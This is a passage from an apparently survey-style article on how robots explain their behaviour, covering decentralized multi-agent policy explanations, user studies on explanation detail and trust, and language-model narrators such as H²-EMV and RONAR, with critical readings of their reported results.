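The 2022 method assumes that the program has access to the state of the whole team at every moment. In many real teams, each robot observes only its own surroundings and keeps its own record, so nobody knows the exact order of events. Boggess, Kraus and Feng developed a version for such teams in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025).

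Suppose robot 1 completes task A and then works with robot 2 on task C. Robot 2 goes on to task D, while robot 3 completes task B elsewhere. The program combines the three robots' records in a *Hasse diagram*, a graph in which an arrow from one task to another means that the first came earlier. Task C links the records of robots 1 and 2, so the program can place A before C and C before D. B has no arrows to the other tasks because it could have happened at any time.

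When someone asks when robots 1 and 2 do task C, the program uses the diagrams from many runs. It marks tasks like B as uncertain, runs the Quine–McCluskey algorithm and converts the formula into text saying that A must be complete and B *may* need to be. Hayes and Shah's system could not express this uncertainty. For "why not" questions, the program looks for conditions that are missing in the situation the user describes, and some of these can also be uncertain. Answers to "what" questions also distinguish tasks that follow from tasks that may follow.

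"May" is accurate here but easy to misunderstand. It can mean only that the records don't show whether B came before or after C, and B may have no connection with C at all. A co-worker who hears that B may need to be complete will probably think that the robots sometimes wait for it. Some of the conditions stated as certain are odd too. In one published example, the condition for agents 2 and 4 to complete a task is that agent 2 must complete the task and agent 4 must complete the task.

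Boggess and colleagues compared the new version with Hayes and Shah's method, which they applied to each robot separately before merging the results. The table shows how many conditions the answers to "when" questions contained in the largest test for each task:

| Task | Robots | Tasks to complete | Certain conditions | Uncertain conditions | Conditions in the merged answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
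| Search and rescue | 9 | 7 | 9 | 2 | 54 |
| Collecting food | 9 | 9 | 13 | 11 | 104 |
| Warehouse | 4 | 19 | 0 | 153 | 267 |
| Opening doors for one another | 7 | 6 | 8 | 3 | 20 |

The new answers are much shorter, but only those in the first and last rows are close to usable. An answer with 153 uncertain conditions gives a warehouse worker almost no information, and Hayes and Shah's cap on clauses would probably have prevented it. Boggess and colleagues attribute the uncertainty to the warehouse robots' highly asynchronous work, which also makes the warehouse test the closest to the problem they set out to solve.

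The diagrams are even smaller, averaging eight nodes for the search-and-rescue team compared with 534 in graphs based on CAPS, but each diagram covers one run, while the graphs cover 100. The 100 diagrams for this team were all different, so together they contain about 800 nodes. Boggess and colleagues suggest showing the most frequent diagram to help predict future behaviour, but this does not help much when every diagram occurs once. They point out that the diagrams can be grouped into a few types by number of arrows, but two diagrams of the same type can show the tasks in a completely different order.

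In a study of the summaries, 20 participants answered an average of 4.25 out of six questions correctly with the new method and 3.1 with the CAPS-based graphs. For the new method, they saw a table of robots and tasks and a list of ordering rules, which the program produced from its diagrams of the three most frequent plans, rather than the diagrams themselves. Participants rated the new summaries slightly higher for completeness, with no clear difference on the other six measures. Boggess and colleagues suggest that people may have been used to the flowchart style of the graphs.

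In a separate study, 21 people answered significantly more questions correctly with the language explanations than with the merged answers, for all three types of question. The effect sizes were between 2.16 and 2.96, and researchers usually call 0.8 large. Participants also rated the language explanations higher on every measure and did not need more time to answer.

Part of the advantage probably comes from the choice of questions. Participants had to predict which tasks would or could happen, but the merged answers never mentioned uncertain tasks, so anyone who relied on those answers was bound to miss some. The scenarios were also small, with four robots and four tasks, and no participant had to read anything like the 153 conditions from the warehouse.

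Neither the 2022 nor the 2025 work tested fault-finding. Boggess and colleagues list debugging as one use of their 2022 explanations, but the "why not" questions were only about whether the robots would act differently on a second map. Participants did not have to work out which robot was at fault or what to repair, which the co-worker at the conveyor would have to do.

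## How much detail listeners needed

CoBot's route program can describe one trip under 36 settings, and a programmer can limit an answer about a policy to any number of clauses. Rosenthal and her co-authors checked their texts only by counting words and numbers, and Hayes and Shah compared theirs with an expert's. Other researchers have tested different amounts of detail on people, using either robots that explain a route or a decision or software such as a music recommender.

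The studies' results depend heavily on what they measured. *Preference* is which account a listener likes better. *Trust* is her willingness to rely on the robot, which researchers measure with questionnaires or by whether she follows its advice or looks away from the robot. *Understanding* is whether she can correctly describe or predict what the robot does. *Task performance* is how well she does her own job with the robot's help.

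A text can succeed on one of these and fail on another. For example, an office worker might enjoy a full account of the robot's trip and still not know why her parcel is late.

### Directions for visitors

*Directions Robot*, a 2014 study by Bohus, Saw and Horvitz at Microsoft Research, called for different amounts of detail along a route. It describes a small humanoid robot that stood on a table near the elevators and told people how to reach offices and meeting rooms. The robot's program skipped very short stretches of the path and merged others. If the directions still had too many steps, it summarised the rest, for example by telling the visitor which wing the office was in. Visitors therefore got the most detail about the start of the route, the part they needed first.

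In the second of the two weeks that Bohus and colleagues analysed, people asked the robot 154 questions about places in the building. By the end of the conversation, the robot had given the right directions for 83% of them. Many people were only testing the robot. By a cautious estimate, people really needed directions in 23% of the conversations with such questions, and in those the robot's directions were always correct. But nobody checked whether the visitors arrived, and Bohus and colleagues write that they had not yet assessed how effective the directions were.

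Their advice on detail is therefore their judgement as designers, based on building the robot and watching it work. They found that directions for long paths were hard to understand and remember. They suggest giving a summary first, then finding out which details the listener wants. The robot could also name landmarks, such as a copy room just before a turn, and choose a path with fewer turns even if it is slightly longer. For a very complicated route, it might simply point towards the destination. Some visitors set off while the robot was still talking, perhaps because they had already heard enough.

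*FurNav* (2023), on another robot that gives directions, contrasts directions that use landmarks with "skeletal" directions, which list only the moves, such as going forward and turning left. CoBot's Level 3 narrations are close to skeletal directions, and its Level 4 narrations use landmarks. The *FurNav* design attaches landmarks to the points where a walker must make a decision. CoBot's narration of the trip to Office 7416 only partly did this, because it named the kitchen but not the turn.

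### Expecting a robot's route

A visitor has to remember directions until she arrives. Someone who works near a robot may need much less detail, because she mainly wants to know whether she can ignore it and keep working. Researchers call the length of time she is willing to look away *neglect tolerance* and use it as a measure of trust.

*Why did the Robot do That?* (2017), a poster from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, shows CoBot's landmark narration alongside a one-sentence account of distance and time. It claims that automatic explanations increase trust but presents no data on this and does not compare the effects of the two texts.

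*Impact of Explanation on Trust of a Novel Mobile Robot* (Rosenthal and Carter, 2020) measured neglect tolerance with a video game. Each of 60 participants played Snake on a laptop while a toy robot drove across a large picture map beside them for about a minute. They had to press a button if the robot entered a certain kind of square, such as a comet on the space map. Half of them were also told that the robot's program was supposed to avoid those squares. Every participant did this on three maps, and the robot entered one of those squares on two of the maps.

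Across all three maps, the explanation made no significant difference to game performance or trust ratings. Participants who had heard it pressed more keys and lost less often on the first two maps, but this difference had disappeared by the third. Rosenthal and Carter conclude that an explanation helps while a robot is still unfamiliar. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The change across maps was only just significant for key presses (p = 0.045), and the direct comparisons between the groups were not significant. With three game measures and 16 survey questions, a few low p-values are also likely by chance.

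The explanation also affected how people judged mistakes. Participants who knew what the robot was supposed to avoid were more inclined to call it faulty when it entered a forbidden square, while those without the explanation just reported the move. If a robot tells its co-workers more about its intentions, they will also notice more of its failures, which may justifiably lower their trust.

That experiment tested whether an explanation helps at all, not how detailed it should be. *The Impact of Route Descriptions on Human Expectations for Robot Navigation* (Rosenthal, Vichivanives and Carter, 2022) compared several kinds of description. The researchers gave participants an explanation of a robot's path and measured how well participants predicted the path, how they divided their attention between the robot and a dot-tracking task, and how predictable and trustworthy they rated the robot.

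The explanations significantly affected people's ability to predict the path. Those that most reduced people's attention to the robot were concise and did not require a mental transformation. Examples of such a transformation would be working out which way an oncoming robot will go from the words "turn left", or finding a pair of coordinates in a real corridor.

This study is more relevant to the choice among CoBot's settings than any of the earlier ones. It is evidence against giving coordinates to anyone except a programmer, and against describing every stretch of the route to someone who is busy. But the result about conciseness concerns attention, and the text that lets people look away soonest may not best help them predict the route. Looking away is also desirable only if the robot is reliable. The study also doesn't cover the late delivery, where the office worker wants to know about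 a trip that is already over.

### Explanations that helped with a decision

A robot that gives advice has to tell people enough for them to decide when to ignore it. Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016), in *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams*, tested this with an online game in which a participant and a simulated robot search a town. The robot scans eight buildings for danger and reports whether each is safe. The participant then decides whether to put on protective gear, which takes time. If she enters a dangerous building without it, she dies in the game and the team has to restart the search.

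In a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), the robot cannot observe the state directly and has to work with probabilities. Templates can turn parts of this model into sentences about what the sensors detected, how likely the robot considers a danger, how often a sensor fails, or what the robot expects to gain from an action.

Wang and colleagues recruited 220 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and analysed the data of 202, each of whom played three missions with one of eight robots. Four of the robots were always right, while the other four had a faulty camera that missed gunmen, so they sometimes called a dangerous building safe. In each group, one robot gave only its verdict on whether a building was safe, and the other three each added a different explanation: readings from the chemical sensor and camera, readings from those two and a microphone, or the robot's confidence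 as a percentage.

With the reliable robot, the explanations made no significant difference to trust, understanding or performance. With the faulty one, some of them made a large difference:

| | Verdict only | Two sensors | Three sensors | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words in the published example | 12 | 61 | 46 | 19 |
| Trust in the robot's ability (1 to 7) | 4.31 | 4.28 | 6.07 | 6.15 |
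| Self-reported understanding (1 to 7) | 3.66 | 4.46 | 5.71 | 5.51 |
| Successful missions | 52.2% | 43.0% | 93.7% | 97.0% |
| Correct decisions | 71.9% | 74.0% | 87.0% | 91.9% |
| Decisions that followed the robot's advice | 74.2% | 77.0% | 81.5% | 84.6% |

On every measure except following advice, the three-sensor and confidence explanations did about equally well, and significantly better than the other two versions. The longest message was of little use because participants had no way to know whether to believe the camera when it found no gunmen. The microphone gave them a second source, because it could pick up a suspicious conversation in a building that looked empty. The confidence figure was useful because it fell when the sensors disagreed, so participants could learn to put on the gear whenever it was low.

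The effect on trust is harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues wanted people to know when to trust the faulty robot, not simply to trust it more. Participants' decisions suggest that this worked. Those who heard the confidence figure went against the robot's advice in 15.4% of their decisions. The other percentages in the table imply that they were right to do so in at least 7.3% of all decisions, or nearly half the times they went against the advice. But they rated the robot's ability at 6.15, close to the average of 6.46 for the robot that never made a mistake. A researcher could not tell from the rating alone whether people had learned to work around the faulty camera or had stopped worrying about it.

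The comparison has some weaknesses. The verdict-only and two-sensor versions ran in a first round, and the researchers designed the other two after that round showed little benefit. They also removed some advice about the gear, so the two-sensor and three-sensor texts differ in more than the microphone. All 18 people with incomplete data had received explanations. Going by the planned group sizes, that is 11% of the 160 participants with explanations and none of the 60 without. If some of them gave up because of the extra reading, the averages leave out the people who liked it least.

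### Feeling informed and being informed

Wang and colleagues measured understanding by asking participants how well they understood the robot's decisions. The average was 5.98 out of 7 for the reliable robot and 4.70 for the faulty one, although both gave the same kinds of explanation. Participants probably felt they understood a robot that was always right because they never had to question it. *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (2023), which describes the same eight robots, reports that people rated the capable robot more positively but did not necessarily perform better given its ability.

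The confidence figure also made people feel that they understood the faulty robot, though it did not explain how the robot reached a verdict. Wang and colleagues found this concerning, because someone who only hears a percentage cannot tell that the camera is broken. Similarly, if the idle inspector on the conveyor reported low confidence, a co-worker would know not to rely on it, but not whether to move the part or clean a lens. The template for sensor failures could have named the camera, but only if the robot's model included the fault, and the study did not test that template.

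Researchers have found a similar gap with visual explanations. In the virtual-reality study *Immersive Explainability* (2025), participants could see which information a robot used to navigate. When the display also showed the beams of its laser distance sensor, participants felt better able to perceive, understand and predict how the robot processed information. However, they did not do significantly better on a ranking task that tested their understanding. When asked how the robot chose its path, nearly all participants talked about the objects in the scene rather than what the robot could sense or do.

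More information can even improve one kind of understanding while worsening another. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues divided 124 people with no AI training into four groups and had them study a reinforcement-learning agent in a simple strategy game. One group saw which parts of the scene the agent focused on, another saw bars for the types of reward it expected, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. Only the group with both explanations described the agent significantly better than the group with none. But these participants also had a much higher mental load, and in some situations they were worse than everyone else at predicting the agent's next action.

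People's preferences are not a reliable guide either. Wang and colleagues cite a study of medical decisions in which people did better with percentages such as 67% than with frequencies such as 2 out of 3, but said they preferred words to numbers. Listeners might likewise prefer the Why program's "not sure" to "78% confident", but the number makes it easier to set a confidence level below which they ignore the robot.

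### Truthful and complete explanations

Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too much, too little, or just right?*, distinguish two properties that people tend to group together as "detail". An explanation is *sound* to the extent that it describes a system truthfully, and *complete* to the extent that it covers the whole system. A policy description is therefore unsound if it overstates and incomplete if it understates.

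The researchers gave 17 people explanations of a music recommender that differed in soundness and completeness, then examined each participant's *mental model*, or idea of how the recommender worked. Completeness mattered more than soundness. Some kinds of additional information improved the mental models, and participants found the more complete explanations better worth the effort. When soundness was very low, they found the explanations more demanding and stopped trusting them.

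The study had only 17 participants, so its findings are only suggestive, and the priorities may differ for a robot. Soundness probably matters more on a factory floor than it did in this study, where someone who misunderstood the recommender only had to skip a few songs.

Chiyah Garcia, Lopes and Hastie (2020), in *Natural Language Interaction to Facilitate Mental Models of Remote Robots*, apply similar ideas to drones and other vehicles that operators cannot see directly. An assistant called MIRIAM answers the operators' questions by text or speech. The paper proposes further work and contains no new experiment, but it reports on an earlier study, *Explainable Autonomy* (2018), in which participants rated statements about their understanding of what the vehicles were doing and why, before and after receiving an explanation.

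The explanations improved mental models only marginally, but how the models changed over time depended significantly on what the assistant communicated and how. The 2018 study concluded that it was best to give several possible reasons, tersely worded. In Kulesza and colleagues' terms, this gives the operator a more complete set of reasons with less detail about each.

None of CoBot's settings includes reasons, so they do not offer this combination. For the late delivery, several terse reasons might be a crowd, a closed door and a wait at the elevator. The office worker would learn from this list what could have gone wrong, but if the robot recorded a nine-minute wait at the elevator, it should just tell her that.

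### Statements with "and", "or" and "not"

Policy answers add another difficulty because listeners have to work through their logic. Booth, Muise and Shah tested how well people do this in *Evaluating the Interpretability of the Knowledge Compilation Map* (2019). Knowledge compilation rewrites a logical formula in an equivalent form that a computer can process more easily. One such form is disjunctive normal form, which Hayes and Shah's 2017 policy explanation system uses for its answers.

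Booth and her co-authors generated logical explanations for the decisions of agents in highway driving, emergency triage and a finger-counting game called chopsticks. They measured how quickly, accurately and confidently people understood the explanations in different forms. The domain, the size of the formula and negated connectives, as in "not both", all significantly affected comprehension. The formal properties that researchers usually associate with interpretability did not strongly predict it.

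The effect of size supports Hayes and Shah's decision to minimise their formulas. Their use of disjunctive normal form also avoids negated connectives, because "not" can apply only to a single predicate, and each predicate has its own phrase for when it is false. The inspection robot can report that it waits when the feed is off or the part is out of reach, which is much easier to follow than the equivalent "I wait when it is not true that the feed is on and the part is within reach".

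The two effects can also conflict. The everyday wording of McCluskey's three-variable example, "some but not all", is far shorter than the minimised formula but contains a negated connective. Listeners might not all find the same version easier.

The number of clauses a listener can manage depends on the subject, which is a problem for any fixed cap. Three clauses may be manageable for a driver hearing about lanes and distances but too many for someone hearing about symptoms. A programmer who sets the cap for one workplace would have to test it again in another.

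### Length and reasons as separate settings

Many comparisons give one group both more words and more reasons, so they cannot show which helped. Kumar and Edan (2025), in *Improving robot understanding using conversational AI*, separate the two. *Verbosity* is how precisely the robot describes what is wrong, and *justification* is whether it gives a reason. Each can be low or high, which makes four levels of explanation.

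Their robot arm sorts cubes onto shelves, and the researchers deliberately gave it cubes that it did not recognise or could not reach. The robot first reports only that an error has occurred. If the user asks what the error is, it describes the problem more precisely. If she asks why, it adds a reason and tells her what to do. In one version of the dialogue, the robot answers this last question tersely, for example by saying that the item is incorrect and she should swap the cube. In the other, it uses a full sentence to describe the problem, give the cause and ask her to fix it.

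Five of the ten participants resolved the error with the terse version and eight with the fuller one. Kumar and Edan present this as a feasibility study and report no statistical test. The same ten people probably used both versions. If so, a difference of three people would occur by chance about one time in four, even in the best case, where nobody did worse with the fuller version. The published sample also pairs the terse reply with a wrong cube and the fuller one with a cube out of reach, and one of these errors may be easier to fix.

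The experiment also did not test justification separately, despite the four levels. Both versions give a reason when the user asks for one, so they differ only in the verbosity of that reply. Testing whether the reason itself matters would require a group that gets a precise description of the error but no reason.

### Different tasks and different listeners

Concise route descriptions best let people look away from a robot, but a fuller reply may have helped people fix its errors, and people understood a recommender better when its explanations were more complete. Much of this apparent conflict comes from differences between the tasks. A person who wants to ignore the robot only needs to know that it will stay out of her way, and every extra sentence takes time from her own work. Someone fixing a fault needs enough detail to tell it apart from other possible faults, which a short text may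 leave out.

Wang and colleagues' results fit this explanation. A 19-word message with a confidence figure was enough for participants to decide about the gear, so the 46-word message had no advantage. If participants had been asked to repair the robot, the confidence figure would have been useless and the sensor readings valuable. The best amount of detail can therefore change from one question to the next, even about the same robot.

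How much detail people need depends partly on the listener. *Explanation Fiends and Foes* (2013), a study of how people respond to explanations of new products, describes "fiends", who are dissatisfied without a detailed account of how a product works, and "foes", who understand less when the explanation is detailed than when it is coarse. If robot users differ in the same way, a study that reports only averages could find that detail has no effect even though it helps half the participants and confuses the rest.

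In *The Role of Perception, Acceptance, and Cognition in the Usefulness of Robot Explanations*, Kopecka, Such and Luck examined how users' characteristics affect the perceived usefulness of explanations that give a robot's beliefs, its goals or both. They note that it is not simple to work out which characteristics matter. Perceived usefulness is closer to preference than to understanding, so a robot that adapted to it might give people the explanations they like rather than the ones that help them.

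A robot could let listeners choose the level of detail, as CoBot did with its three dimensions. But the physicians who used MYCIN could also choose and seldom did, so many people will probably hear the designer's default.

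## Language-model narrators of robot experience

People wrote every phrase template that CoBot and the kitchen robot ARMAR-III could use. Researchers later tried to replace the templates with neural networks trained on simulated robot data and automatically generated questions. *Learning to Forget* (Bärmann, Plewnia and colleagues, 2026) reports that these networks struggled with new experiences and with questions worded differently from the training data. Most recent narrators use a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to continue a passage plausibly. It needs no training for a particular robot, but it cannot take in weeks of camera images and joint angles at once, so other programs first have to turn the robot's record into text.

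### A tree of memories

*Learning to Forget* describes H²-EMV, which runs on the humanoid robot ARMAR-7. (EMV stands for episodic memory verbalization.) It extends H-EMV, a system from 2024. Both store the robot's experience in a *history tree*, in which each summary covers the nodes below it:

| Level | Content | What creates it on ARMAR-7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Raw observations, such as images and joint readings | The robot's sensors and software |
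| 1 | A scene: the objects present at one moment | Rules, using the robot's own model of the scene |
| 2 | An event | Rules: a new event begins when the scene changes, someone speaks, or an action starts or ends |
| 3 | A goal | Rules, based on which of the robot's skills called which |
| 4 and above | Summaries of longer periods | A language model |

At Level 3, for example, if the skill for bringing someone an object calls the grasping skill, the grasp becomes a subgoal. The lower levels therefore depend on the robot's own program, much like the event log in the earlier kitchen system.

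From Level 4 upwards, the language model decides which nodes belong together and summarises them. In one published example, the robot has opened a microwave, put a potato inside, closed the door and switched the microwave on. When it switches the microwave off, Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from 2024, groups this action with the earlier ones and writes the new summary "I cooked Potato_4 in the microwave". A template program could list the five actions, but it could call them cooking only if somebody had defined cooking in advance.

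H-EMV builds the upper levels from a complete recording when someone asks a question, while H²-EMV updates them as the robot works. The model compares each new node with the latest groups and either adds it to one of them or starts a new group, then repeats the process one level higher until nothing changes. It can also revise earlier groups, for instance when a user's next request shows that two tasks were parts of a single task.

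Language models often ignore timing when they group events. If someone switches a robot off in the evening and on again in the morning, the robot will be in the same place, so the model may treat the two days as one activity. H²-EMV therefore also groups events by time and doesn't show the model events that are too far in the past.

### Finding an answer in the tree

To answer a question, a language model reads the summaries near the top of the tree and opens the ones that look relevant, working down until it finds the answer. It can also search for nodes by meaning.

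Suppose CoBot had such a memory and the office worker asked why it was late. The model might open today's summary, then the one for her delivery, then the goal of reaching her floor, where the events show that the robot spent nine minutes in front of a shut elevator door. It would not have to read about the other deliveries. But if the summary for the day were only "I delivered parcels", the model would have little basis for choosing which branch to open. In most of H²-EMV's failures on ARMAR-7, the tree similarly contained the information, but the model did not retrieve it.

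### Learning what to forget

A tree that keeps everything never stops growing, so H²-EMV deletes old nodes. Each node has an expiry time τ and a default lifetime Δt, such as 15 minutes for a raw observation or one day for a goal. When a node expires, a language model rates its relevance α, and the program extends its life:

new τ = τ + α · Δt

A goal with a relevance of 3 stays for three more days, and one with a relevance of 0 is deleted. The model can also keep a node forever. A deleted node leaves a placeholder, so the robot still has a record that something happened at that time.

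The model bases its ratings on a list of plain-language rules, which it updates when a user complains that the robot has forgotten something. One rule in the published examples is to keep the exact time of any encounter with a valuable item, such as keys. GPT-5 revised the list in one of these examples.

In a live test, a user asked ARMAR-7 which people it had met, and the robot could recall only one unnamed person. The user told it that this was important to remember. Later, the robot gave the name of the person it had met most recently, with the place and date. The earlier kitchen system let users filter the record but not influence what went into it.

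### How often the answers were right

Bärmann and colleagues tested H²-EMV on simulated household tasks and on 20.5 hours of recordings from ARMAR-7. They joined episodes into longer histories and asked about similar events in two rounds. The first question came after the details had expired, so H²-EMV was likely to fail. It then received feedback telling it to remember such events, and the second question tested whether it had learned from this. The table gives the share of fully correct answers in each round:

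| | 5 simulated episodes | 25 simulated episodes | ARMAR-7 recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| H²-EMV | 20%, then 34% | 14%, then 20% | 12%, then 20% |
| H-EMV | 58%, then 44% | 42%, then 22% | 32%, then 44% |
| Flat list of goals, no forgetting | 54%, then 58% | 70%, then 72% | Not tested |

GPT-5 graded the simulated answers and agreed with human labels on 92% of 200 samples. For ARMAR-7, people checked every grade.

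According to the paper's abstract, H²-EMV maintains accuracy while reducing memory size by 45% and computation at question time by 35%, and its accuracy rises by 70% in the second round. These figures match the results on the short simulated histories, where accuracy rose from 20% to 34%, a relative increase of 70%. In the second round on those histories, H²-EMV did at least as well as a version that never forgot. But H-EMV gave more fully correct answers than H²-EMV in every test, including 22 versus 10 out of 50 in the second round on ARMAR-7. If partly correct answers also count, the gap in that round narrows to 52% versus 48%.

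Between rounds, H-EMV's fully correct answers on ARMAR-7 increased, and the share of answers that were at least partly correct fell by only two points. Bärmann and colleagues also write that its performance on ARMAR-7 fell notably, which these results don't support.

Learning from feedback saved relatively few details. For 64% of the second-round questions about short histories and 80% of those about long ones, H²-EMV had already deleted all the relevant low-level records. On long histories, a version that did not learn from feedback answered 22% of the second-round questions correctly, slightly more than the full system.

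The flat list, which has no summaries above the level of goals, was the most accurate system in both simulated tests. On short histories, it used 9,800 tokens (the pieces of text a language model reads and writes), compared with 14,600 for H-EMV. On long histories, it used 37,000, compared with 21,000 for H-EMV. Earlier tests had shown that even longer lists eventually exceed the amount of text a model can use effectively. H-EMV's tree is thus a compromise for robots that run for a long time, and every layer of summaries can lose the detail that someone later asks about.

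During several weeks of live use, the tree lagged behind the robot by 47 seconds on average and 7.2 minutes at worst. This doesn't matter for most questions about the past, but an office worker who asks about a delay as soon as the robot arrives may get an answer that misses the end of the trip.

### From sensor data to narration

The earlier system REFLECT (Liu, Bahety and Song, 2023) used a hierarchical summary to explain failures. It converts images, sound and the robot's state into text and prompts a language model to identify what went wrong. A planner then uses the explanation to try to correct the failure and finish the task.

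RONAR, which Wang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *I Can Tell What I Am Doing*, developed at the University of Washington, also narrates when nothing has gone wrong. They tested it with GPT-4o on Stretch, a mobile robot with one arm, so the results reflect the language models of 2024. The program works in five steps:

1. It takes a snapshot of the camera images, the robot's joints and base, and the task planner every 0.2 seconds.
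2. It selects the snapshots that seem important, which it calls key events.
3. For each key event, it finds the sharpest image within one second, because blur makes objects harder to detect.
4. It writes three summaries: one of the surroundings, one of the robot's body, and one of the plan so far, including which steps succeeded or failed.
5. The language model writes the next piece of narration from these summaries, the earlier narration and the mode that the user has chosen. It reads the earlier text so that it does not repeat itself.

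To select key events, the program adds up movement in the camera image and in the robot's joints and base since the last key event:

S = Σ max(0, z)

z is how many standard deviations a measurement lies above its average for the task. A key event occurs when S exceeds 80 or the planner moves to a new step. For example, if movement adds 2 to S in every snapshot, a key event will occur about every eight seconds.

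Wang, Liang and colleagues checked how many failures had a key event within 1.5 seconds:

| Selection | Average number of snapshots | Failures caught |
|---|---|---|
| Every snapshot | 1,018 | 100% |
| Movement (threshold 5) and planner steps | 251 | 74% |
| Movement (threshold 80) and planner steps, as in RONAR | 30 | 62% |
| Planner steps only | 12 | 57% |

The saving is large, but at RONAR's setting, 38% of failures had no key event close by. A later key event may still show the result, such as a cup on the floor, but the narrator then has to infer how it got there. Adding movement measurements to planner steps more than doubled the number of key events but caught only five percentage points more failures.

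The summary of the robot's body contains both numbers and everyday language. In the published example, an arm at 19.23% of its maximum extension is also described as "My arm is mostly retracted and not moving much." The mode determines which version the listener gets. *Alert* mode reports only what needs the user's attention. *Info* mode gives a short account in several sentences without numbers or part names, and *Debug* mode includes every detail. For the late delivery, the office worker would probably choose Info and the programmer Debug.

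### Finding failures with RONAR

Wang, Liang and colleagues recorded 70 runs of four household tasks, such as putting a cup in the sink and hanging up a hat. Human experts labelled when and why each failure occurred and how to recover from it. Most failures involved handling objects.

RONAR was about 11% better than REFLECT at predicting and explaining failures, and about as good at finding when they occurred. REFLECT was at some disadvantage because it normally uses sound and Stretch has no microphone. RONAR's explanations were also 11% better than those GPT-4o gave when it received the raw sensor data as text, and 29% better than those it gave when it received the data as a vision-language model. Summarising each kind of data first therefore seems to help. Without information about the robot's body and plan, explanations were 19% worse by the same measure, which suggests that camera images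 alone are not enough.

In the first of two user studies, 24 people rated the naturalness, informativeness and coherence of narrations of three moments from the recordings. They did not rate whether the narrations were true. RONAR averaged 4.50 out of 5 overall, compared with 4.13 for GPT-4o given the raw data as text and 2.81 for REFLECT.

In the second study, the same people used four interfaces to look for failures in recordings. One showed only video, another added graphs of the sensor data, a third showed key events without narration, and the fourth added RONAR's narration in Alert and Info modes. Participants had to give the time of the failure and explain it in one or two sentences. They did best with the narration, although their accuracy was similar with plain video. The clearer benefit was that they needed much less time. The sensor graphs did not make them more accurate than video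 alone, so the extra data helped only after a program had interpreted it.

The paper claims that RONAR makes failure recovery more efficient, but participants only identified failures, which is the first part of recovery. They did not repair anything or give the robot instructions. The study also did not compare the three modes, so it does not show how much detail participants needed.

### Settings, prompts and the model's own choice

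CoBot's route program had an explicit setting for each dimension of the verbalization space. The newer systems handle the same choices differently:

| | CoBot | H²-EMV | RONAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level of detail | Separate setting | The model chooses | One of three modes |
| Part of the experience | Building, floor or landmark | Whatever the model retrieves for the question | The latest key event |
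| Vocabulary | Separate setting | The model chooses | Depends on the mode |
| Names | Hand-labelled map | The robot's scene model and skills | Object detector, planner and robot description |
| Second request | Changes one setting and keeps the rest | Starts a new search of the tree | A different mode |

RONAR's modes are explicit settings, but the model receives them in its *prompt*, the text containing its instructions. The modes also combine choices that CoBot kept separate. CoBot's landmark narration offered a detailed account in everyday words, but a listener can't ask RONAR for one, because only Debug mode gives every detail and it also includes numbers and part names.

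Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues (2026), in *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models*, kept a separate setting for the level of detail. In their experiment, a robot arm and a person inspect metal cases for computer drives together. A conventional program compares two runs of the task, using an *ontology*, a formal database of things and the relations between them. It selects facts for one of three levels of specificity and strings them together. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss:20b then rewrites the result in shorter, simpler language. The researchers compared 18 runs in pairs, which gave 153 texts at each level. In a second test, they also asked the model to shorten its first answer:

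| Average number of words | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected facts | 28 | 742 | 1,789 |
| Rewritten by the language model | 19 | 105 | 132 |
| After a request for a shorter version | 17 | 63 | 61 |

The rewriting is clearly useful, because 1,789 words about two inspections is too much to listen to. But it also removes most of the difference between Levels 2 and 3, and the second request removes the rest. The setting controls how many facts the model receives, but not how many the listener hears. CoBot's levels overlapped too, but anyone could predict from the algorithm when they would. The model's output was less predictable. For one pair of runs at Level 3, it produced 941 words that a readability formula rated even harder to read than the original.

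Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues also let the user set a time interval. In H²-EMV, the user includes the time in her question, as in "When did you last move to the counter?" This is more natural than a setting but less reliable, because H²-EMV sometimes retrieved an earlier visit when asked about the last one. Places are probably harder for H²-EMV than times, since its tree follows the order of events, so several visits to the kitchen can be in different branches.

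The newer systems have a much less restricted vocabulary. RONAR can describe a joint angle in words that nobody wrote for that robot, whereas the kitchen program would have needed a new template. However, two narrations of the same event may use different words, and a listener cannot tell whether the difference is meaningful.

People still have to supply some labels by hand. RONAR's object detector can name a cup or sofa without a labelled map, but programmers still describe the robot's parts and name the steps of each task. ARMAR-7's record contains commands such as moving to a location named "counter", and somebody has to specify where the counter is. For a CoBot in a new building, an object detector might recognise a kitchen from its sink and fridge, but it could not determine that a plain corridor is called the 7400 corridor.

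### Asking again

Like CoBot, robots that use *behaviour trees* (branching plans of their tasks) can give more detail on request. According to LeMasurier et al. (2024), Han and colleagues divided such a tree into goals, subgoals, steps and actions. The robot first gives a short explanation, then answers follow-up questions about the details. Users preferred this approach.

A language model can respond to many more phrasings of a request for a change. On average, requests for a shorter version reduced the length at all three levels, with no significant loss of readability. But the user cannot choose what the model leaves out. In the published example, the first answer describes one run as typical and the other as atypical. The shorter version still describes the first run as typical but omits that the second was atypical, which may be why someone asked about that run.

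H²-EMV has a different problem with follow-up questions. During the live test, a user asked ARMAR-7 whether it had reached the fridge, and it said it had not. When the user asked "Why not?", it said it had never tried. When asked both questions together, it said it had stopped on the way because the navigation was aborted, but that its history did not record why. The dialogue program used the earlier conversation to interpret "Why not?", but it searched the tree afresh each time. CoBot's program could not have changed its account this way, because it reworded the same route.

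### Templated and generated explanations of failures

RONAR's user studies did not include a template narrator, so they cannot show whether people do better with generated text than with fixed sentences. LeMasurier, Tagliamonte and colleagues made this comparison for robot failures in *Templated vs. Generative* (2024). They gave a language model the robot's behaviour tree in the format Han and colleagues had proposed.

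Das, Banerjee and Chernova had tested an earlier kind of generated explanation in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures* (2021). They recruited 45 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and showed them simulated robots failing at tasks in an office. One group received no explanation, another received hand-scripted explanations, and the third received explanations generated by a trained model. Both the scripted and generated explanations described the context of the failure and what the robot had done before it.

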